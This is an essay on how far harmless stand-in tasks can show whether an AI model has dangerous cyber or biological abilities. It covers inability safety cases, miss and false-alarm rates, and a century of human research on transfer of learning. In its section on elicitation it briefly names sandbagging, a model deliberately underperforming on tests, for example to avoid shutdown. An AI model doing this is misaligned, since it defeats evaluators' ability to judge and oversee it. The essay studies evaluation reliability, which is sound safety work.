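# Near and Far Transfer: What Research on Human Learning Says About Harmless Stand-ins for Dangerous AI Tasks

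## What a harmless test task is supposed to show

Transfer of learning means applying skill or knowledge gained on one task to another. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly to find out whether what people learn in classrooms or training courses helps them elsewhere, and they have often found that skills carry over mainly to similar tasks. The same question now arises in AI testing. Companies that build large AI models, and the government institutes that check them, want to know whether a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Often they give the model a harmless task that resembles the dangerous one and use the score to infer whether it could help with the real thing.

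An *analogue task* is a harmless test task that an evaluator uses in place of a hazardous one. The hazardous task is the *target task*, the one the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. Many AI researchers call an analogue task a "proxy task".

Evaluators use harmless stand-ins because measuring performance on the target task itself would mean letting someone attempt it with a capable model's help. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) cite ethical and security concerns and conclude that researchers should rely on safe approximations. They acknowledge that performance on a stand-in does not always predict performance in the real setting. They also note that malicious work differs from ordinary work in important ways, since its methods are obscure and the concern is the most determined user rather than the average one.

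### The inability argument

A high score on an analogue task is a warning, while a low score serves as reassurance. The reassurance rests on an *inability argument*: the model is safe because it is unable to do a given kind of harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* describes this as the argument people make implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a system is safe.

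Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, explain how Google DeepMind puts the argument into practice. The company assembles a suite of tasks, decides what score would indicate that a model is capable enough for misuse, and introduces safeguards only if a model reaches that score. They describe a version of the reasoning that they call naive: if the developer's own staff cannot use the model to cause a stand-in harm, an outsider cannot use it to cause a real one. They add that this needs supplementing, since an outsider may put in far more effort than the staff did.

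Developers still use this argument, but it has become harder to defend. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 placed the model, with some uncertainty, below the company's threshold for helping to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some developers have warned that their evaluations cannot rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber abilities, and that current tests in general are not yet good enough to rule out a given ability.

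*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed version of the argument, applied to cyberattacks. It presents the argument as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Engineers prepare safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways.

Goemans and colleagues start their argument from a risk model, which specifies who attacks, by what means and against what. For example, a person without technical expertise might use the AI system to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer examines at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that cannot manage those is unlikely to manage harder ones. The ability described in a risk model is too broad to test directly, so the developer then chooses analogue tasks to stand in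 for it. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a practice computer system. One set tests finding flaws, and another tests exploiting them.

The developer then sets a threshold, the score that would mean the AI system can raise a non-expert to the level of, say, a cybersecurity apprentice. To set it, the developer needs to know how people at different skill levels do on the same challenges with only internet search. Finally, the developer tests the model, and if its score stays below the threshold after a serious effort to bring out its best performance, the developer concludes that the system does not pose this risk.

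The argument depends mostly on one step in this chain, which Goemans and colleagues call substitution, in which the developer replaces a claim about ability in the world with a claim about a score on a task suite. They consider this sound if failure to reach the threshold implies that the risk model is of no concern. They accept two grounds for believing that. Solving the challenges may take much the same steps as the real attack, or the challenges may predict success at the real attack for some other reason. These grounds require different evidence, and a developer who has evidence for one may still lack it for the other.

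Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, state a stricter condition: a system that fails the harmless analogue must be unable to do the dangerous target task. The condition fails if there is even one route to the harm that evaluators did not foresee and that bypasses the skill they tested. They think evaluators could perhaps justify the condition for misuse by people, provided the evaluators understand the threats as well as the attackers do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might reach the same end by a method no human would use.

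In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports results from an ordinary biological design exercise built with Dyno Therapeutics. Anthropic describes the exercise as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of the ability to design novel sequences. The model receives a small set of measurements, works out how certain sequences relate to their function, predicts the function of others, and proposes new ones. Fifty-seven skilled people had done the exercise since 2018, providing a human baseline. Opus 4.8 beat the 90th-percentile human score on prediction but fell short of the 75th percentile on design.

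Because the tested skill is described as "insufficient", a high score should not be read as proof of the dangerous ability. An inability argument needs the skill to be "necessary", and that claim has less support. Anthropic's stated rationale is that sequence design feeds into many hazardous pathways. That is a reason to watch the ability, but it does not show that a model weak at this exercise is weak at design generally. The exercise withholds nearly all information about where the sequences come from, so a model that relies on background knowledge could do badly here and better on a problem it recognizes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in DeepMind's case, judging that the test results gave moderate support to claims about the tested tasks but only weak support to the broader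 claims of inability in deployment.

### Near and far transfer

Research on human learning distinguishes near transfer, where learning carries over between similar tasks or settings, from far transfer, where it carries over between very different ones, though there is no sharp line between the two. Suppose a cook learns to scale a soup recipe from four people to six by multiplying every quantity by one and a half. Doing the same to a stew is near transfer. Seeing that the same multiplication applies when mixing concrete for a path 50% longer than the one in the instructions would be far transfer.

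The soup and concrete problems differ in their *surface features*, meaning their content, wording and setting, which can vary without changing the solution method. They share a *structure*, the relations that determine how to solve them. In both, all the quantities must keep the same proportions. Two problems with the same structure but different surface features are *isomorphs*.

A designer of analogue tasks tries to remove the hazardous content from a task and keep its structure. Ideally the result is an isomorph of the target, but many analogue tasks reproduce only some of the steps. Even a true isomorph leaves open whether a model that solves it would also solve the target, because the model may not recognize that the two problems share a structure. A cook, for example, may know kitchen arithmetic thoroughly and never think to use it when mixing cement.

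### Training transfer and performance correlation

"Transfer" can refer to two different measurements, and applying human research to AI testing depends on distinguishing them. *Training transfer* is the effect of learning one task on performance or learning speed in another. To measure it, an experimenter tests people on task B, trains some of them on task A, and tests everyone on B again. *Performance correlation* is the degree to which people who score high on one task also score high on another, whatever the cause. To measure it, an experimenter gives both tasks to a range of people and compares their scores, with no training required.

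The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth, whose 1901 experiments began much of the modern work on transfer, already saw the difference. They remarked that correlations would be a neater and more convenient way to study transfer than training people and testing them twice. If improvement in one ability raises another, people who rank high in one should tend to rank high in the other. But they noted that inborn capacities for both could produce the same pattern, so a correlation need not mean that improvement in one had improved the other. They did think they could safely take an absence of correlation as evidence that no improvement had carried over.

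For example, pupils who do well in history may also do well in physics, because reading skill, effort and a quiet place to work help in both subjects. Extra history lessons might still not improve their physics marks. Performance correlation would then be high and training transfer close to zero.

An evaluator of AI models needs to know how well scores on the analogue correlate with ability at the target. The model is already trained, so it doesn't matter whether skill at one produced skill at the other or both came from a common source, such as greater model size and more training data. A common source is a problem, however, when tests are used as early warnings about future models. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that if a third factor produces both the dangerous ability and the milder one that evaluators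 are watching for, the two may appear together and leave no time to react.

Most research on people measures training transfer, because teachers, employers and armies want to know what their teaching achieves. A disappointing result from a training experiment does not show that analogue tasks are poor predictors, because people who gain nothing on task B from practice at task A may still rank in much the same order on both.

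The training research bears on AI testing less directly. Suppose a model learned the target skill from training material specifically about the target. An analogue task will detect this skill only if it carries over from the target to the analogue. If skills stay close to the material on which a system learned them, the model can fail the analogue and still have the dangerous ability. This risk is smaller when ability comes mostly from a broad common source, because the source that supports the target will usually support the analogue too. The value of an analogue task therefore depends partly on how the tested models acquired their abilities. The transfer that matters runs from the hazardous task to the harmless one, whereas a typical training study examines transfer from the practice exercise to the real job.

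### Misses and false alarms

The inference from analogue to target can fail in two directions. In the first, a system passes the analogue but cannot do the target task. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a person who passed the driving exam but drives badly. Batalis also notes that most people will find it easier to pick the capital of Laos from a list of four cities than to name it unprompted. Similarly, a model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly when it could not have produced the answer without the options. Among systems that cannot do the target task, the share that pass the analogue is the *false alarm rate*.

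A system may also fail the analogue task even though it can do the target task. A baker who has resized the same dough every morning for years may get a school worksheet on proportions wrong. Similarly, a model that learned a hazardous task in specialists' terms may fail a stand-in with invented names and an unfamiliar format. The *miss rate* is the share of systems that fail the analogue task among those that can do the target task.

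A good test keeps both rates low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) sets a similar standard for any benchmark, that high scorers should have the ability being tested and low scorers should lack it. It treats whether that ability extends to real use as a separate question. For an analogue task, the two questions can't be separated, because the ability it is meant to test is the ability to do the dangerous task.

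False alarms waste money and time, because a developer adds safeguards or delays a release unnecessarily. They don't weaken an inability argument, which applies only once a model has failed the test. Misses do undermine it, because the model failed despite having the dangerous capability. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety studies should therefore reverse the usual priorities of behavioural science and treat an overlooked danger as the more serious error. Lowering the pass mark reduces misses but increases false alarms.

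In these terms, the strict condition in Barnett and Thiergart is a miss rate of zero, which few tests achieve. Goemans and colleagues note that the claims in their own template are all-or-nothing, and suggest that developers assign each claim a probability and carry the probabilities through the argument. The calculation is short for the step from analogue to target.

Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that a model has a 20 percent chance of being able to do the target task. Suppose also that models unable to do the target task fail the analogue 90 percent of the time, so the false alarm rate is 10 percent. If the model fails the analogue, how likely is it that it can still do the target task? Among 1,000 models with the same 20 percent chance before testing, 200 would be capable and 800 would not.

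| | Miss rate 5 percent | Miss rate 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that fail the analogue | 10 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Incapable models that fail the analogue | 720 of 800 | 720 of 800 |
| All models that fail | 730 | 800 |
| Share of failing models that are capable | 1.4 percent | 10 percent |

With *p* for the prior probability, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, the probability that a model is capable given that it failed is

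*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

With a miss rate of 5 percent, the failed test lowers the evaluator's estimate from one in five to about one in seventy. With a miss rate of 40 percent, the same failure only halves the estimate, to one in ten, which offers little assurance about a hazard that could kill many people. To bring the estimate below 1 percent from the same starting point, the evaluator would need a miss rate under about 3.6 percent.

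The false alarm rate has less influence. If it were 50 percent, a model that failed the analogue would still have a 2.4 percent chance of being capable of the dangerous task at the lower miss rate, and about a 17 percent chance at the higher. The prior matters a good deal. If an evaluator raised it from 20 to 50 percent, as they might for a much stronger model, the chance after a failed test would be 5 percent at the lower miss rate and 31 percent at the higher. An equally accurate test would then support a weaker conclusion, which is one way to understand the AI Security Institute's warning that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold.

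Failure on more analogue tasks is more reassuring only if the tasks miss different capable models. For example, two tasks might each have a miss rate of 40 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. If their errors are independent, a model that fails both has a 4.7 percent chance of being capable. If the same capable models fail both, perhaps because both tasks are unfamiliar to them in the same way, the second task adds nothing and the chance stays at about 10 percent or slightly above.

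All these inputs are illustrative assumptions. An evaluator cannot estimate the miss rate from the analogue task alone, because the estimate requires systems whose ability at the target task, or at something close to it, is already known.

### Whether the model is trying

A model may also fail a task it could have done because of weak elicitation. *Elicitation* is the prompting, tools and further training used to bring out a model's best performance, and when it is weak it adds to the miss rate however well the analogue matches the target. Barnett and Thiergart describe a 2024 case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt. Two models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, also improved at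 the sequence-design exercise when Anthropic gave them reports of eight earlier attempts and allowed 24 hours of tool use instead of two.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude from such cases that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper one, so a failure is not in itself strong evidence of inability. They are right that a failure cannot prove inability, but it would be strong evidence of inability if the task had a miss rate of only 5 percent. In practice, evaluators seldom know whether the rate is 5 percent or 40.

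Goemans and colleagues distinguish ordinary failures to elicit a model's full ability from sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose, for example to avoid being shut down. A sandbagging model could fail a test task with exactly the same structure as the target task, so similarity between the tasks would not protect the evaluator. Research on skill transfer offers little help with this problem, so the comparison between people and models that follows assumes that the model is trying.

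## Theories of what carries over from one task to another

A harmless task can stand in for a hazardous one only if the two require some of the same abilities. Psychologists have disagreed for more than a century about how broad such shared abilities are. If they are general powers such as reasoning or attention, performance in one subject is good evidence of performance in any other. If they are narrow skills, two tasks can look equally hard, or belong to the same subject, and still share few of them.

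### Formal discipline

*Formal discipline* is the belief that demanding study strengthens the mind in general, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. On this view, pupils should learn Latin or geometry even if they will never use either, because the reasoning and attention they develop will help them with everything else. The cognitive scientist Niels Taatgen traces the idea to Plato in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013).

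This view was still common among educators around 1900. In 1903 Thorndike published a selection of statements from about fifty books on psychology and teaching. One writer said that arithmetic formed habits of attention and accuracy, and that science lessons strengthened the power of observation. Another recommended German for building up the scientific intellect. Thorndike complained that these writers used only vague phrases to explain how the subjects had such effects.

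If formal discipline held for AI models, analogue tasks would be easy to design, because a hard reasoning test on any subject would show whether a model could do a hazardous task that requires reasoning.

### Thorndike and Woodworth's experiments

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, measured training transfer between closely related tasks.

In one experiment, six people estimated the areas of pieces of paper. The test set included 13 rectangles of nearly the same proportions and 27 triangles, circles and irregular figures, all in the same range of sizes. Each person had a card showing squares of 1, 25 and 100 square centimeters for reference. They trained for one to two thousand trials using only rectangles with similar proportions to those in the test, and looked up the true area after each guess. They then retook the original test without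 the corrections.

The table gives each person's average error after training as a percentage of the error before, so a figure below 100 is an improvement.

| Person | New shapes | Rectangles of the trained shape |
|---|---|---|
| T. | 70 | 67 |
| Be. | 19 | 29 |
| Br. | 83 | 61 |
| J. W. | 175 | 111 |
| W. | 118 | about 26 |
| E. B. | 75 | 42 |

The median error fell by about half on the rectangles and by about a fifth on the new shapes. Two people got worse at judging the new shapes. Removing the corrections also increased errors. At the end of training, with corrections, average errors on rectangles of comparable size ranged from 0.4 to 4.0 square centimeters. On the retest, without corrections, average errors ranged from 3.3 to 14.7 for rectangles and 5.2 to 21 for the other shapes.

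Thorndike and Woodworth found that people's accuracy was uneven even within the skill they had practiced, judging areas. One person's error was 6.2 square centimeters for areas of 41 but only 3.1 for areas of 42. With only ten judgments at each size, any single jump like this could be random, but in four of the six sets of judgments they examined, the jumps were too frequent or too large to be due to chance. They concluded that people had learned to judge many particular sizes, each partly independently of similar sizes.

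Their other main experiment was more like schoolwork. Five people practiced marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after this practice, they marked words with other pairs of letters, misspelled words, and the letter A in a sheet of 500 capitals. Thorndike and Woodworth report that neither the speed nor the accuracy gained in practice carried over in full. On pages like those used in training, the clearest gains in accuracy were for words with *s* and *p*, where the share people caught rose by 19 percent, and words with *e* and *r*, where it rose by 13 percent. Both pairs include a letter they had practiced looking for.

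Eight other people took three of the tests twice with no training in between. Their times fell by 5, 9 and 14 percent, although they also missed more words. Merely repeating a test can therefore produce gains of this size, and some of the gains after training were smaller. One participant, T., spent 90 minutes marking verbs and became 18 percent faster at it, but only 3 percent faster at marking other parts of speech. Another, W., practiced on verbs for about 250 minutes and became 30 percent faster. W.'s time on other parts of speech fell by about 4 percent, while errors rose from 15 to 50.

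These experiments are weak by modern standards. The groups were tiny, and Thorndike and Woodworth describe no untrained comparison group for the area estimates. The pages that people marked before and after training often differed in difficulty. When someone became faster but less careful, the researchers had no way to weigh the time saved against the accuracy lost. Thorndike and Woodworth called their work "rough" and claimed to show only general tendencies.

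They also tested only closely related tasks, so they never examined whether Latin improves reasoning. For distantly related tasks, they relied on common observation, some preliminary experiments and unpublished correlations from two colleagues. They measured immediate performance on the second task, but acknowledged that training might leave this unchanged and still help a person *learn* the task faster.

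They concluded from these results that "spread of practice occurs only where identical elements are concerned", though they presented this as likely rather than proved. This became known as the theory of *identical elements*. Thorndike's favorite example was that practice at addition improves multiplication, because multiplying large numbers includes adding and because both require some of the same eye movements.

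According to *Transfer of Learning* (Perkins and Salomon, 1992), Thorndike later compared pupils who had studied Latin with pupils who had not, and found that Latin gave no advantage in other school subjects. He thought Latin had seemed to make pupils able because able pupils chose it and went on to do well. People had mistaken a performance correlation for training transfer.

### Judd and general principles

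The American psychologist Charles Judd held that people carry over general principles, and that how a subject is taught matters more than what it contains. His best-known evidence is an experiment, published in 1908, in which fifth- and sixth-grade boys threw small darts at an underwater target. Because light bends as it leaves the water, the target is not where it appears to be. One group received a full explanation of refraction and the other none.

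With the target under 12 inches of water, both groups did about equally well, because everyone first had to learn to throw the dart. When Judd reduced the depth to 4 inches, the boys who knew the theory adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors. Judd thought the untaught boys had learned a habit suited to one depth, while the taught boys had a principle that covered any depth.

Judd did not publish the number of boys or any scores, and the groups were matched only by teachers' opinions of how bright the boys were. In 1941 Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder studied the same problem with better controls. They replaced the darts, which tended to bounce off the water, with an air gun and had 90 eighth-grade boys shoot at the target. A third of the boys received no explanation, a third read a short account of refraction, and a third read the same account plus a sentence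 stating that displacement increases with the depth of the water. Hendrickson and Schroeder counted the shots each boy took to reach the first of three successive hits.

| Group | Shots at 6 inches | Shots at 2 inches | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Explanation | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Explanation with a sentence on depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

The boys with the fullest explanation did best at both depths, although only their lead over the uninstructed group at 2 inches was fairly reliable statistically. This supports Judd's view that knowing a principle helps, but not his more striking claim that untaught boys struggle when the depth changes. All three groups improved by about three shots, and the advantage of the best-informed boys was about the same at the second depth (1.40 shots) as at the first (1.37). Practice therefore carried over about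 equally well with or without the explanation.

Perkins and Salomon offer a way to reconcile the two accounts. They distinguish "low road" transfer, in which a familiar-looking situation triggers a well-practiced response, from "high road" transfer, in which a person deliberately looks for a general pattern and applies it elsewhere. A car driver who rents a truck uses low road transfer, because the steering wheel and gear shift prompt the right movements. A chess player who asks what "control of the center" would mean in politics uses high road transfer. They add that an identical element can be very abstract. Branching arteries and an electrical grid, for instance, both deliver something to every part of a region.

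This account allows for far transfer, but high-road transfer requires the person to notice the connection, and people often don't. For example, people who read about a general attacking a fortress often don't see how the story applies to a medical problem about radiation. The account also leaves "element" very loosely defined. If an element can be anything from an eye movement to the idea of a distribution network, almost any two tasks share one.

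### Rules as elements

In 1985 the psychologists Mark Singley and John Anderson proposed defining the element of transfer more exactly, as a *production rule*, a single step of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". In text editing, for example, a rule might be "if the goal is to delete this line and the cursor is on it, press control-k". A researcher writes out all the rules a person needs for each of two tasks and counts how many are the same.

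With such a count, a researcher can predict how much learning one task will save on another. *Percentage savings* is the share of the usual learning time that earlier training removes:

savings on B = (time to learn B from scratch − time to learn B after A) / time to learn B from scratch

If all rules take equally long to learn, and people learn A completely before starting B, the fraction of B's learning time saved equals the number of shared rules divided by the number of rules in B. Suppose task A needs 40 rules, task B needs 50, they share 30, and each rule takes an hour to learn. Learning A first cuts the time for B from 50 hours to 20, a saving of 60 percent. Learning B first cuts the time for A from 40 hours to 10, a saving of 75 percent.

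The two tasks share 30 rules, which make up a larger part of the smaller task. For predicting transfer, their similarity therefore depends on which task is learned first.

The asymmetry is useful to someone designing an analogue task. Let A be the harmless analogue and B the hazardous target. A model that has mastered the target knows 30 of the 40 rules for the analogue. That would be a good result in a learning experiment, but a test may give the model no chance to learn the other 10. If each of those is essential, the model fails the analogue even though it can do the target, which is a miss.

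The designer could remove everything from the analogue that the target does not require, such as an invented notation that the solver must work out first. The analogue would then require only 30 rules, all of which a model capable of the target task already has. This would cause more false alarms, since a model could pass with only 30 of the target's 50 rules. But misses undermine an inability argument and false alarms do not, so the trimmed task is the better choice for that purpose.

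Production rules also run in one direction, from condition to action. *The Role of Examples and Rules* (Anderson, Fincham and Douglass, 1997) describes an experiment in which some people practiced working out what code in the programming language LISP would produce, while others practiced writing code to produce a given result. Each group was much better at the direction it had practiced. A later study found the same asymmetry but also some transfer in the reverse direction. A test of whether someone can explain a procedure may therefore be a poor guide to whether they can devise one, even when both require the same facts.

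Singley and Anderson tested their theory on students from a secretarial school who had never used a text editor. They worked three hours a day for six days. Some students used Emacs, which displays a page of text, for all six days. Others began with one or both of two older editors, ED and EDT, which show one line at a time, and moved to Emacs on the fifth day.

Singley and Anderson measured transfer by comparing people who switched editors with people who had used the new editor all along. Beginners with ED needed 115 seconds per edit on their first day. People who first used ED on day 3, after two days with EDT, needed 46 seconds. Those who had used ED from the start needed 44 seconds by day 3. Two days of practice with EDT had therefore saved 69 seconds per edit, which is 97 percent of the 71 seconds saved by two days with ED itself.

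Singley and Anderson counted the rules that text editors share, weighting each rule by how often people use it. This measure accounted for much of the transfer between the two line editors. People who switched to Emacs showed about 62 percent transfer, but shared rules accounted for only 33 percentage points of it.

### Breaking rules into smaller parts

Taatgen argues that production rules are too large and too specific to be the units of transfer. To delete a line, a user presses control-k in Emacs, types a period and *d* in ED, and types *d* in EDT. If the keystroke is part of the rule, these are three different rules and practice with one should not help with another. Yet apart from the keystroke, the user follows the same steps in all three editors: check that the instruction calls for deleting a line, check the current stage of the job, issue the command and move on.

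Taatgen therefore splits each rule into a task-specific part, such as the keystroke, and a set of tiny general steps. Each step either compares two pieces of information or copies one from one place to another, for example from vision to memory. His computer model of the mind has 1,188 possible comparisons and 504 possible copying steps. With practice, the model joins steps that often occur together into larger units. Many of these units contain nothing specific to one task, so the model can reuse them in a new one.

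Taatgen illustrates this with counting. To count from two to five, a person recalls the number after two, checks whether it is five, and if not, repeats the process. To decide whether a canary is an animal, a person can recall that a canary is a bird, check whether "bird" is the category in question, and if not, recall that a bird is an animal. The two tasks differ in content but share the same opening and repeating steps. A model that has already learned to count needs only one more learning step to master the animal version of the opening rule.

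The table compares both theories with the students' results for the planning part of each edit, where most of the learning happened. The figures are percentages of transfer.

| Stage of the edit and switch | People | Shared rules | Taatgen's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the line, ED to EDT | 87 | 68 | 81 |
| Finding the line, EDT to ED | 91 | 75 | 90 |
| Finding the line, either one to Emacs | 61 | 39 | 66 |
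| Making the edit, ED to EDT | 105 | 90 | 90 |
| Making the edit, EDT to ED | 99 | 85 | 92 |
| Making the edit, either one to Emacs | 62 | 27 | 57 |

Predictions based on shared rules differ from the human figures by 20 percentage points on average, compared with under 7 for Taatgen's model. Most of the improvement comes from the switch to Emacs, where few complete rules match but many of their parts do.

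An experiment Renée Elio published in 1986 also suggests that people reuse general parts. Participants memorized a six-step procedure for rating water quality, solved 50 problems with it, and then switched to a new procedure. They were fastest on steps that had stayed the same. But even when both the calculations and the way the results fitted together had all changed, they started the new procedure faster than they had started the old one.

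In Taatgen's model, the longer someone trains on one text editor, the less that further training transfers to another. Early practice builds general units, and later practice mostly builds rules that fit only that task. He cites limited evidence of the same pattern in people. If the pattern holds more widely, a highly specialized expert may do less well on an analogue task than one would expect from their skill at the target task.

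Taatgen also applies the model to far transfer, including experiments in which training on memory or task-switching improved performance on an apparently unrelated attention test. In his explanation, the training teaches people to prepare before each item appears, which helps in both tasks. He also notes that several attempts to replicate another well-known result of this kind failed, so it is uncertain how much far transfer there is to explain.

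### Nine dimensions of distance

Counting the parts two tasks share requires a detailed description of both, which evaluators seldom have. The psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci took another approach in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002). They argued that a century of dispute over far transfer had made little progress because researchers were comparing studies that were "far" in different ways. They replaced the single scale from near to far with nine dimensions. Three concern the content of what a person learns, and six the context in which the person learns and uses it.

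The content dimensions are the learned skill (such as a specific procedure or a general principle), the performance change that researchers measure (such as speed or accuracy), and the memory demands (whether a person only has to carry out the skill or must also recall it and recognize that it applies). The context dimensions are the knowledge domain, the physical setting, the time since learning, the purpose of the activity, the social setting, and the modality (the form the task takes, such as writing or manual work).

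A written test on planning an ordinary laboratory experiment might serve as an analogue for hazardous laboratory work. For a person who has taken a course in laboratory methods, the pair could be placed like this:

| Dimension | Written planning test | Physical laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Learned skill | Choosing and ordering steps | The same, plus manual technique and finding faults |
| Performance change | Marks for a correct plan | Whether the work succeeds, and how long it takes |
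| Memory demands | The question indicates what knowledge to use | The worker must notice what the situation requires |
| Knowledge domain | Biology | The same or a neighboring branch of biology |
| Physical context | A desk | A laboratory |
| Temporal context | Days after the course | Months or years after it |
| Functional context | An examination | A practical goal |
| Social context | Alone | Alone or in a team |
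| Modality | Reading and writing | Handling materials and instruments |

The test and the work share a knowledge domain but are far apart on most other dimensions, so good marks on the test don't establish that the person could do the work. An evaluator who looked only at the knowledge domain would call the transfer between them near.

The placement changes when an AI model takes the test. A model doesn't forget once its training has finished, so the time since learning matters little. If the model only gives written advice, its task has much the same modality in the test and in real use. The person who follows the advice must then turn it into manual work, and a test given only to the model does not measure how well people do this. Memory demands still apply to the model. An exam question usually makes clear what it is about, whereas a novice asking for help may leave out the detail that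 matters.

The nine dimensions help an evaluator describe how an analogue differs from its target, but they do not measure the distance between the two, because they have no weights. An evaluator cannot tell from the list whether a change of modality reduces transfer more than a change of subject, or whether two small differences matter more than one large one. Barnett and Ceci call it misguided to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They find substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions and report that researchers have yet to test critical conditions for many key questions.

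### Choosing elements after the fact

A serious objection to every theory based on shared elements is that a researcher can make it fit any result. If practice carries over, the researcher can look for something the tasks have in common and call it the shared element, and if it doesn't, the researcher can say that the tasks shared too little. A theory used this way can't predict whether practice will carry over.

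This problem was already present in the area experiment, where Be. was the only person who improved more on the new shapes than on the trained shape. Thorndike and Woodworth explained that Be. had discovered a constant tendency to err in one direction and learned to correct for it, and they counted this habit as an identical element. They may well have been right, but their design gave them no way to identify the habit before they saw the result. A follower of Thorndike could just as easily count Judd's principle of refraction as an element. Thorndike's own definition didn't help, because it required identical elements to involve the same activity of brain cells, which nobody could observe.

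Computational models answer part of this objection, because their builders must write down the elements before calculating how much transfer to expect. *Transfer between text editors* (1987) used an existing production-rule model to predict training times, then tested the predictions in an experiment with two full-screen editors that differed only in whether the user typed the action or the object first. The results supported the predictions. Singley and Anderson's account of Emacs was badly wrong, which is also useful evidence because it shows that the theory could fail.

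Taatgen's better results are a weaker test of his model than they appear. He built the model decades after the editor experiment and knew what it had to reproduce. He says he listed each rule's conditions and actions separately because this was necessary to capture the observed transfer. The program then reorders the steps of each new task to maximize their overlap with old ones. He also set the learning speed separately for each group of experiments, from 0.02 to 0.2. He gives reasons for these choices, such as differences in what people already knew, but each choice gave him some freedom to fit the data.

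His model still made testable predictions, and one of them was false. It predicted that training on a single simple task would make people worse at a later memory test, but the training did not have that effect. More recently, Hoekstra, Taatgen and Martens acknowledged in *Obstacles to the skill-based approach* that models of this kind still cannot freely reuse skills built for other tasks. One obstacle is that a rule in these models applies only when all its conditions are met, whereas people seem able to use a skill when the fit is imperfect.

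The best advance predictions therefore concern near transfer between tasks simple enough for someone to write out every step. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for a large AI model, although researchers can search a network for components that two tasks share. Before testing, people who know the target task can still list the steps it requires, mark those the analogue includes, and note anything only the analogue requires. They can then commit to a prediction, for example that a model will do worse on one version of the analogue than on another. If they make the list only after a model has failed, they can easily find a shared element that makes the failure look reassuring.

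## Experiments on people given the same problem with different content

An evaluator who lists the steps two tasks share can see what a solver could reuse, but not whether the solver will think to reuse it. Psychologists have studied this by giving people problems with the same structure but different content, and comparing how well they do with and without a hint that the problems are related.

### The radiation problem

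The best-known of these problems comes from psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumor, and surgeons cannot operate. Strong rays would destroy the tumor but also the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The task is to destroy the tumor and spare the tissue. A good answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Only 2 of the 42 people Duncker tested reached this answer, and both needed prompting.

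In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) wrote a story with the same structure. A general wants to capture a fortress in the middle of a country. Many roads lead to it, but they contain mines that a large force would set off and a small group would not. The general divides the army into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all reach the fortress at the same time.

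In one experiment, 47 students read this story and were told that it might give them hints for the radiation problem. Of the 47, 76 percent proposed converging rays, compared with 8 percent of 50 students who read no story. Another 45 students read a story with the same general, fortress and roads, in which the general divided the army in the same way, but only to stage a parade that the whole country could see. In this group, 49 percent proposed converging rays. The parade story had the same solution as the fortress story and nearly the same surface features, so the lower rate suggests that people also used the match between the general's problem in the fortress story and the radiation problem.

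All the students who read a story in that experiment knew it might be useful. In a later experiment, 27 students memorized three stories, including the one about the fortress, for what appeared to be a study of memory. They then received the radiation problem. Twelve read a sentence saying that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 of the 12 (92 percent) solved the problem. Of the 15 who did not read that sentence, 3 (20 percent) solved it, and 2 of those 3 gave incomplete answers and said they had not considered using the stories. The two groups remembered the fortress story equally well.

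The result was less extreme when students read only the fortress story. Of 17 students, 41 percent solved the problem without a hint, and a further 35 percent solved it once Gick and Holyoak told them to use the story. Another group of 20 worked on the problem for ten minutes before reading the story, to test whether an unsolved problem made people more alert to a useful parallel, but they were no more likely to see it. One of ten students who read an unrelated story solved the problem, and did so before reading it. Later writers usually summarize these results by saying that about 10 percent of people find the solution without the story, 30 percent with it, and 75 percent or more once someone tells them to use it.

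### Noticing, mapping and applying

To use the fortress story, a person has to notice that it is relevant, map its parts onto the new problem, and apply its solution. Mapping means pairing the general with the doctor, the army with the rays, and the fortress with the tumor. Applying the solution can require adapting it, since a general can split an army by giving an order, but a doctor may need several machines to produce several rays.

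Some people did fail at the later steps. One participant read a version in which the general digs a tunnel under the mines. This person matched the two situations carefully but got stuck, because the mines lay near the surface, whereas healthy tissue surrounds a tumor on all sides. Another saw only that the general had gotten new information and that the doctor might too, which suggested no treatment.

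Most failures, however, occurred because students did not notice that a story they had read applied to the problem. Among the students who memorized three stories, 80 percent failed without a hint and 8 percent failed with one, although the hint did not identify the story or explain how it applied. Of the 17 who read only the fortress story, 10 failed at first, and 6 of those 10 succeeded after the hint. These groups are small, but other researchers have repeatedly found the same gap between results with and without a hint.

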